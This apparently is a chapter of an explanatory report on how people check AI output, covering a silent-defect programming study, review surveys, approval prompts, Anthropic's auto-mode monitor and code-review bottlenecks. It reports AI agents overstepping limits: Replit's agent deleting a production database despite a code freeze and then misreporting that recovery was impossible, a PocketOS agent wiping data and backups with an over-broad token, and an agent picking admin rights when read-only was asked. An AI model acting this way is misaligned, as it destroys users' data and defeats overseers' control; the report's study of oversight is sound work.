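After a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This may be because a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them, though the researchers call the result suggestive. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about as many silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

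The evidence for a longer-lasting improvement is stronger. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although they made extra checks about as often (in 92% of tasks, then 91%). They had become better at recognising the defects. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect there might be a trap in the questions. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone did the second round after the first. Even so, learning about specific mistakes seems to have improved people's checks without lowering their confidence.

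The experiment was harder than ordinary work in some ways, because participants had never seen the code, had no colleague to ask, and had little at stake. One said they would have checked more if the task had mattered. It was easier in other ways, because the programs were short, the requirements were written in one place, and a third of the programs contained a silent defect. An office worker whose AI system makes one serious error in 200 documents has far less reason to stay suspicious, and the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that this worker would find a smaller share of the errors. A better agent would make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment was about whether people notice the mistakes that remain.

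### How people check at work

The best-known survey on this subject relies on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. All of them used such tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). The workers said they thought critically mainly to ensure the quality of their work, for example by verifying what the AI had written. According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), the survey also suggests that critical thinking shifts from producing work to verifying information, integrating answers and overseeing the task.

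*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) separates the three kinds of confidence that Lee and colleagues asked about. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident that they could do the task themselves reported more, as did those who were more confident that they could evaluate the AI's answer. General trust in generative AI did not predict critical thinking.

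The survey does not show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, since people who examine its work closely may find more errors and lose confidence in it. The survey also relies on what people remember and are willing to report. In the programming experiment, participants made extra checks in 92% of the silent-defect tasks and could truthfully have said that they had evaluated the agent's work, yet they fixed only 39% of the defects. Answers to a survey question about whether people think critically don't show whether they tested refunds or ran the supplied example a second time.

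Developers also describe their own practice favourably. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 63% said they compared an agent's code with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the changed lines. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests, 21% asked another developer and 12% used another AI tool. Only 2% said that reviewing an agent's code was generally not challenging.

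For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most of them never looked closely at what an agent was doing while it worked. They gave it small tasks and reviewed the result. The researchers identified four assumptions that made this review quicker.

The first was to trust the agent's plan. One developer said they didn't care what the agent did in between. Reading a plan can reveal a misunderstanding early, but a plan to "subtract refunds from the total" would look just as good even if the finished program ignored refunds.

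The second was to trust passing tests. One developer imagined that people might stop reading an agent's code altogether, provided they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured everything the designer wanted. This position is coherent, but the condition is hard to meet. In the experiment, every silent defect passed the required checks, and a participant had to think of the case the agent had got wrong in order to write the missing test.

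A third shortcut was to skim. Developers looked over function names, the agent's summary of its changes or a diagram it had drawn, and investigated anything odd. Skimming can find a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is much less likely to find the defect in the class-merging program, a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been a "less than" sign.

The fourth was to trust the agent in areas the developers did not know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another compared the answers of two agents and was more confident when they agreed. This helps if the agents make independent mistakes, but two models may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. The least skilled participants in the experiment also missed the most defects,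 which is a reason to trust the agent less in unfamiliar areas.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code that agents produce, not as laziness. A developer who sends code back for one correction may have to review all of it again, because the agent can change other parts too. Their sample was narrow. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and all 17 were chosen as experienced users. But there is little reason to expect less experienced people to take fewer shortcuts when they have the same amount to read.

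### When a check is worth its cost

Since nobody can check everything, a sensible reviewer needs some way to decide which checks to make. A check pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check.

Suppose that 2% of an AI system's documents contain a serious error, that each error costs €5,000, and that a check costs €40. A perfect check would prevent an average loss of €100 per document (2% of €5,000), well above its cost. But a check that finds only 39% of errors, the share participants fixed in the experiment, would prevent an average loss of €39, which is less than it costs. With these figures, a check has to find at least 40% of errors to break even.

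A dearer check can be the better buy:

| Check | Cost | Errors found | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim the document | €5 | 6% | €6 | +€1 |
| Review it without a particular aim | €40 | 39% | €39 | −€1 |
| Test the two or three likeliest errors | €50 | 75% | €75 | +€25 |

These figures are also invented, but the experiment gives some reason to expect the last row to do best. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 defects for which they had run a relevant test, and very few of the defects for which they hadn't. It therefore helps to list where this kind of work tends to go wrong, such as refunds, boundary times and sources that nobody supplied, before looking at the particular piece.

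A company that drops the €40 review because it costs more than it saves still loses an average of €100 per document to errors, and it should count that loss when deciding whether to automate the task at all. If the people the AI system replaced made no such errors and the system saves only €70 per document, the company has over-automated, even though it was right to drop the review.

People seem to judge one part of the rule well, the size of the loss. Developers in the interviews let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on, while one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line. People find it much harder to judge how likely their check is to work. A reviewer who believes that a review finds 90% of errors will value it at €90 and spend €40 on it, when it is really worth €39. The reviewer will also pass the document on as checked, so the next reader may look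 less carefully. The chance of finding an error also falls over a long day, as people who must approve one item after another pay less attention to each.

A company can measure this chance by planting known errors in a sample of documents, as the researchers did, and counting how many its reviewers find. The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, because a reviewer who catches misspelled names may still miss invented sources. The company must remove all the planted errors before it releases the documents.

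Deloitte's report shows that a good check can cost far less than the loss it might prevent. If looking up a reference takes ten minutes and an hour of staff time costs A$200, looking up all 141 footnotes would take 23.5 hours and cost A$4,700. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, so the check would have been worth its cost if it had even a 5% chance of preventing the refund, leaving aside the damage to the firm's reputation. The client's staff did look up every footnote, but only after the report was published.

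Deloitte might not have needed to check every footnote. If 12 of the 141 footnotes cited works that did not exist, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the 12, at a cost of about A$670. Finding one would have been reason enough to check the rest. Random sampling would work poorly on the billing program, where only one line was wrong and nothing in the lines around it pointed to the error.

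## Approving an AI agent's actions: a deleted database and the permission prompt

Deloitte could correct its report after publication, but an AI agent that works on live data can do damage before anyone checks its work. Replit lets customers build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, its agent deleted a customer's production database, which held the application's real data, even though the customer had told it not to change anything.

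### What the Replit agent could do and what it had been told

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was building an application for SaaStr without a developer. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies after nine days and more than 100 hours of work.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. But these instructions were only text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's system forced the agent to comply. The agent had direct access to the production database because Replit used one database for both testing and real data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two.

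According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event, in words a person might use. The agent also wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin then announced that the rollback, a function that returns a database to an earlier state, had worked. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented the deletion, but he would have challenged what the agent told him about it.

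Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Within days he announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so its experiments don't directly alter live data. Customers can also restore a production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

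Separating the databases protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions, whereas the planning mode protects it only while the user stays in that mode. SaaStr complained that the mode still wasn't an enforceable freeze. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, says such modes are nevertheless an increasingly common response to the problem.

### A nine-second deletion and a disputed sign-off rule

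A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent deleted the production database and the backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. Some rental firms then could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

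The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this itself with an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation before the deletion. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, the most recent restore point elsewhere was months old, and the lost records had to be reconstructed by hand.

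Most of this comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. But Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the agent's statement, which fits his account. The statement quotes a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, and adds that nobody had asked for a deletion. Like Lemkin, PocketOS had relied on a written rule while the agent had permissions that let it break that rule.

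The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This is the best-known rule on who must approve changes made with AI, but Amazon denies having it. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The Financial Times, which broke the story, had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one no longer mentioned AI.

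Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI had not caused it, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have. It also denied that the sign-off rule existed, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders can't settle this dispute, so the outages are weak evidence about AI-written code.

Amazon does confirm a different rule, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which it introduced after a disruption to its cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times had linked the disruption to an AI agent, and a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers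 access for agents.

Reviewing access is easier than reviewing every change. To review access, a colleague has to judge whether an engineer or an agent needs to alter live systems that day. A senior engineer who signs off each AI-assisted change has to find silent defects in code that someone else's agent wrote, and participants in the programming experiment mostly failed to find such defects.

### How people answer permission prompts

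With a permission prompt, the software enforces the instruction "show me before you do it". The agent proposes an action, which cannot run until a person approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

A permission prompt shows the command but not necessarily its effects. Lemkin thought his test data and his real data were in different databases. If he had seen a prompt to clear the test database, he might have approved it. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a hurried user could have made the same guess.

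Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% that August. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to answer so many prompts. A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work.

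The approval rate can't prove this, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as a careless reviewer who approves them all. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since users may have become less attentive or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

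Anthropic points out that users reject 3% of prompts but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. The higher figure shows that users don't click "yes" to whatever appears. But it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. A plan may take the wrong approach, leave out a feature or make the user realise that they want something else. Every user can judge whether a plan matches their wishes, but a single line of code that deletes files may mean little to someone who doesn't know the command.

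Many people switch permission prompts off, which is the clearest sign that they find them burdensome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. About 62% of users had at some time either bypassed all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, so it made no difference in those sessions how carefully the person would have read a prompt.

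### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.

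Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop"). That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions would happen even if people watched no more closely, because users who turn on auto-approval can no longer correct the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead.

Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases, they already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many of those turns need no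 interruption, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and may have gone well.

Long turns are harder to supervise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who leaves during such a turn isn't meaningfully on the loop. Even a user who is watching may be too late to intervene, since PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds.

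The comparison also covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users aren't representative of people learning to work with an agent, and they may have been bolder from the beginning.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere. It estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would still have 80 irreversible ones.

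### Letting another model approve

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a second AI model does most of the approving. Routine actions go ahead, while the second model checks riskier ones before they run. It considers whether an action is destructive, hard to undo or directed outside the user's environment, and whether the user appears to have asked for it. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

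In one case inside Anthropic, an agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data. It chose a role with full administrative control instead, and the automated check stopped it. A person could easily approve that request, because it looks like the job they asked for.

Auto mode began as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The figures Anthropic used to argue for auto mode came only from Claude Code, so they are weak evidence about agents that send emails or edit spreadsheets for people who don't program.

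OpenAI's agent, Codex, also has an automated option, Auto-review, and a Full Access mode. In a comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode did better than Auto-review, but the comparison covered malicious instructions from outsiders, not an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The comparison therefore doesn't show which product is more likely to prevent an accident like PocketOS's.

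### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the automated check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

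The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how many only one of them caught, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the tester and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone and 76 points more than the tester alone.

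People caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If they had caught these at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have found about 16. They seem to have struggled with the same commands as auto mode, perhaps because those commands looked more ordinary. A second check adds most when it catches what the first one misses, and people rarely did that in this test.

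The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is a natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly and were careless from the start.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, however. Early in a session, when they had answered few prompts, testers still approved about five of every six dangerous commands. A company that only cut the number of prompts might get its staff back to rejecting 17% of dangerous commands, which is still too few to rely on. It would also have to make the dangerous prompts look different from the others, or give people a reason to read them.

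### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to support a decision about that product. It also benefits commercially if agents run longer without stopping. In the same article, it says that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes for merging. For the study, Anthropic chose "clearly dangerous" commands, the kind it had designed auto mode to block, and an independent team might have chosen subtler ones.

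The testers were also working in an environment that existed only for the study, not on their own projects. They had nothing to lose, and could reasonably have thought that deleting something there would do no harm. A developer who approves the deletion of her own company's customer records risks a great deal, and she may recognise the name of the database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful than usual.

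These objections probably don't reverse the result, because real developers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match auto mode on these commands. But the objections matter for the 0.6 points. A careful person who knew the project might catch half of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would raise the combined rate from 89% to 94.5%. The test shows that inattentive approval adds almost nothing to auto mode, but it didn't measure how much careful approval would add.

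Anthropic's earlier figures suggest that asking the user for approval could catch some actions that the automated check misses. In March, Anthropic tried the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed the problem in at least some of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users who read the prompt could correct that mistake, because they know what they meant to allow.

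The March sample and the August test differ too much to show whether auto mode improved in between. The 52 cases in March were real and often depended on what a user had meant, while the 1,053 commands in August were staged and obvious. A buyer who wants to know how auto mode will handle an overeager agent should give the 17% it missed in March at least as much weight as the 11% it missed in August.

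The catch rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In March the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, or about 40. A person interrupted unnecessarily 40 times in 10,000 actions has far more reason to read each interruption than a person who answers every permission prompt.

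Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the test, this comparison involved people's own projects. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how likely a developer's next session is to go wrong.

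### When a person should still approve

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that auto mode was a great improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step back for those who examined every action carefully. It added that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it presented auto mode as at least as safe as manual review on every measure it had tested, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

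The two positions are compatible under the previous section's rule that a check is worth making when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose an hour of a developer's time costs €60 and auto mode is already running. The developer can either glance at every command for ten seconds or spend five minutes on each change to live data. The table uses the test's 0.57% for the share of dangerous commands that auto mode misses but the person catches at a glance. It assumes a proper review would catch half of the 11% that auto mode misses. The other figures are invented.

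| Human check added to auto mode | Cost of each check | Chance that the action is dangerous | Dangerous actions only the person catches | Loss at which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at every command | €0.17 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.57% | About €58,000 |
| A proper review of changes to live data | €5 | 1 in 100 | 5.5% | About €9,100 |

The glance costs a thirtieth as much, but it pays off only if the average dangerous command would do about €58,000 or more of damage, and few commands on a developer's own computer could do that. The proper review pays off at a much lower loss because it is used where dangerous commands are more common and because the person looks carefully. In a company without an automated check, the glance would pay off once the average loss exceeded about €2,500, assuming people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the testers' average. At the 5% the testers caught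 late in a session, the threshold would be about €6,700.

The review still depends on someone who understands the system. Lemkin had no developer, so spending five minutes reviewing a database command might not have helped him. A company without a developer can do more by limiting what the agent can destroy, as Replit did when it separated the databases. PocketOS could have given its agent a token that worked only in the staging environment. A daily backup with another provider would also have limited the loss from the same nine-second deletion to at most a day's bookings.

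## More output than staff can read: Anthropic's workforce and a software firm

A permission prompt takes a few seconds to answer, but the code, reports and messages that agents produce take far longer to read. Someone who directs several agents can receive more in a week than they could read in that time, even if they did nothing else. Two studies from 2026 measured this problem in companies that use agents heavily. Anthropic examined its own staff, and outside researchers followed a software firm that had told its engineers to double their output.

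### What Anthropic found about its own staff

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, by Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Massenkoff and McCrory are economists at the company, Wilmers is a professor at MIT, and Catipon works for the software company Atlassian. The paper draws on employment records, usage data, calendars, surveys, hiring assessments and 17 interviews.

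In March 2026 Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its people for the first time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents that employees personally directed were working six times as many hours as those employees. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

These ratios are rough. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people. For agents, they added up the running time of each agent and its helper agents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits may count as work. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so the agents did not do six times as much work.

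Interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, and the researchers concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". But the 80% figure doesn't measure how busy people were. Time when an employee leaves a session open while she is in a meeting or asleep may also count as waiting. If an agent works for two minutes and then waits eight while she reads the result, it also waits 80% of the time, but she spends that time on oversight.

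The share of employees' interactive sessions used to manage agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions, coordinating several agents and building systems to monitor them. In an April survey, 20% of staff said their job had changed from doing tasks to "managing Claudes", according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, although Inc. Russia notes that the company's growth explains part of this.

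Junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% to 14% after the start of 2025, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. NDTV reports that in April, roughly one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering told Anthropic that AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so it may well employ more junior technical staff than before. But if other companies also hire a smaller share of beginners, fewer people will get the hands-on experience that reviewers will later need.

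The study is not an experiment, and Wilmers and colleagues warn that employees who took up agents may have had more ambitious projects to begin with. They also warn that an AI developer using its own models is not a typical company. Anthropic sells these agents and is preparing to list its shares, so it benefits from figures showing that the agents do a lot of work.

### How long it would take to read everything

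Press accounts of the study differ on how long employees would need to read everything their interactive sessions produce. Financial Express gives 424 hours a week for engineering and research, 43 for finance and accounting, and 35 for sales. These must be hours per employee. Anthropic has more than 3,500 staff, over half of them in technical departments. If 424 hours were the total for about 2,000 people, each would need only about 13 minutes a week, too little to create much of a bottleneck.

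Diario TI says that non-technical staff would need more than half a working week, and Inc. Russia says half their working time. Both are compatible with 35 and 43 hours, but they make the problem sound smaller. Infobae says more than half a working *day* each week, or a little over four hours, which is probably a mistake. By the detailed figures, a salesperson would spend most of her working week reading, and an engineer would need more than the 168 hours in a week.

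The estimates don't show how much of this output anyone needed to read, since an agent may write ten progress messages and three abandoned drafts before it produces a useful page. But the estimates do show that a policy of having engineers read everything would be unworkable.

### A software firm that doubled its output

Anthropic's study is more informative about how much agents produce than about what happens to the work nobody reads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed code through review at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging adds it to the shared code. The company supplied data on 802 developers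 and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. After controlling for company-wide changes each month, the researchers estimated that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and some other methods gave smaller estimates. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

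The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. People approved about half without a comment throughout.

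People did more reviewing, although these percentages make it look like they did less. The table applies the percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 1,000 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed it | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The middle row is the hardest to interpret because someone who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have clicked without reading, as people with approval fatigue do. The median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had little capacity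 to read more closely.

Human review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. In 2026, they took more than about 73 hours. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review.

The available measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This looks more like developers doing more work overall than like AI-written code needing more repairs. Anthropic's researchers likewise found no significant difference between AI-written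 and human-written code in later deletions, bug-related removals or reversals.

He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out slower damage. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the company has altered who approves code changes. Reverts and bug fixes reflect only the errors that somebody noticed, and a silent defect may go unnoticed for longer when fewer people read the code. The measures also miss code that works now but will be hard to change later.

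The researchers call their estimates of the gain an "upper envelope", close to the best that a company could expect. The firm was enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on spending for tools and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12% in older parts, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. That description applies to the gain in output, not to the strain on reviewers. A company with old, tangled code might gain fewer pull requests and still need longer to review each one.

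### What a fixed number of reading hours can cover

A company can estimate the share of output that its staff can read:

share read = pages read per hour × hours available for reading ÷ pages produced

Suppose an employee's agents produce 20 pages an hour during a 40-hour week, or 800 pages. If she can carefully read 30 pages an hour and has eight hours a week for it, she can read 240 pages, or 30%. If the agents double their output, she can read only 15%, and she would need 16 hours a week to get back to 30%. She could also read twice as fast, but she would probably miss more errors.

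Anthropic's estimates include the hours needed to read everything, but not the hours staff have available for reading. The table compares a hypothetical 10 hours a week with a full working week.

| | Hours needed | Share read in 10 hours | Share read in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 35 | 29% | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2.4% | 9.4% |

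More reading time would help substantially in sales but barely in engineering, where staff have to choose what to read or have the agents produce less. Removing the agents' waiting time would worsen the shortage of reading time. If sessions that now wait 80% of the time never waited, the agents could spend five times as long working, and if output rose in proportion, a salesperson would need 175 hours a week to read it.

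Which documents staff choose to read can matter more than how many they read. Suppose agents prepare 1,000 documents a week, of which 100 are payment instructions and 900 are routine letters, and staff have time to read 200. In both groups, 5% of documents contain an error. An error costs €5,000 in a payment and €100 in a letter, and careful readers find 60% of the errors in the documents they read.

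| How staff choose the 200 documents | Errors found | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 6 | €3,540 |
| All 100 payments and 100 random letters | 6 | €15,300 |

Staff find six errors on average either way, but they prevent more than four times as much loss if they read all the payments. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of errors found would see no difference.

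Reading the 100 letters prevents only €300 of the loss, but it is still worth doing because they are the company's only information about the 800 letters nobody reads. On average staff would find three errors in them and would estimate an error rate of 3%. The true rate is 5%, because readers miss four errors in ten, and a company can correct for this only if it knows how many errors its readers miss. Even at a true rate of 5%, staff would have about one chance in 20 of finding no errors in 100 letters, so a clean sample isn't conclusive.

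Sorting documents by stakes also requires knowing the stakes before reading them. A letter that mistakenly promises a customer €20,000 would go into the routine pile. If an AI system does the sorting, it may misjudge the documents that most need a reader, so staff should include some of the documents it labels routine in the random sample.

### Whether unread work is uncontrolled work

Managers have never read everything their staff write. Someone controls a piece of work if she would learn of a serious error in time and could correct it, and reading the work is only one way to learn of errors. The software firm merged many changes without human review and saw no jump in reverts, which is at least consistent with control by other means.

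Tests are the substitute that takes the least work, because a company can write one once and run it on every later version. A rule that no invoice may exceed its order works as well for 10,000 invoices as for ten. But a test covers only the faults somebody thought of, as the programming experiment showed. Tests also help little with work that has no definite right answer, such as advice to an employee about a dispute with her manager.

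If a company can undo an action, it can check the action afterwards. A developer can reverse a faulty change to a website in minutes, so an error may do little harm if customers report it quickly. Checking afterwards doesn't work for a payment to a fraudster or a leaked medical record. Even a reversible change becomes hard to undo once colleagues have built three months of work on it, so reversibility protects the company only if someone notices the error early.

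Sampling works best against errors that recur. Agents running on the same model may repeat the same mistake across hundreds of documents. If one letter in five states the wrong deadline, a sample of 20 has almost a 99% chance of catching at least one, and the company can then hold back the rest. If a single letter in 1,000 contains a disastrous promise, a sample of 200 has only a 20% chance of catching it. For rare and irreversible errors, a company needs limits on what agents can do, or a person who reads every document that could contain such an error.

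The software firm relied mostly on another substitute for human reading, AI review. It can scale with output in a way that human reading cannot, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers. The 84% figure measures how often an automated review took place, not how many defects it found.

Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among the people responsible for it, which tests, backups and samples don't do. Even a team that catches nearly every error may face a fault that no test covers, in code that none of its members has read. He and colleagues therefore advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Where the work is irreversible and nobody can write a reliable test for it,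 a company can still limit its agents' output to what its staff have time to read.

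## Losing skills by not practising: doctors, programmers and students

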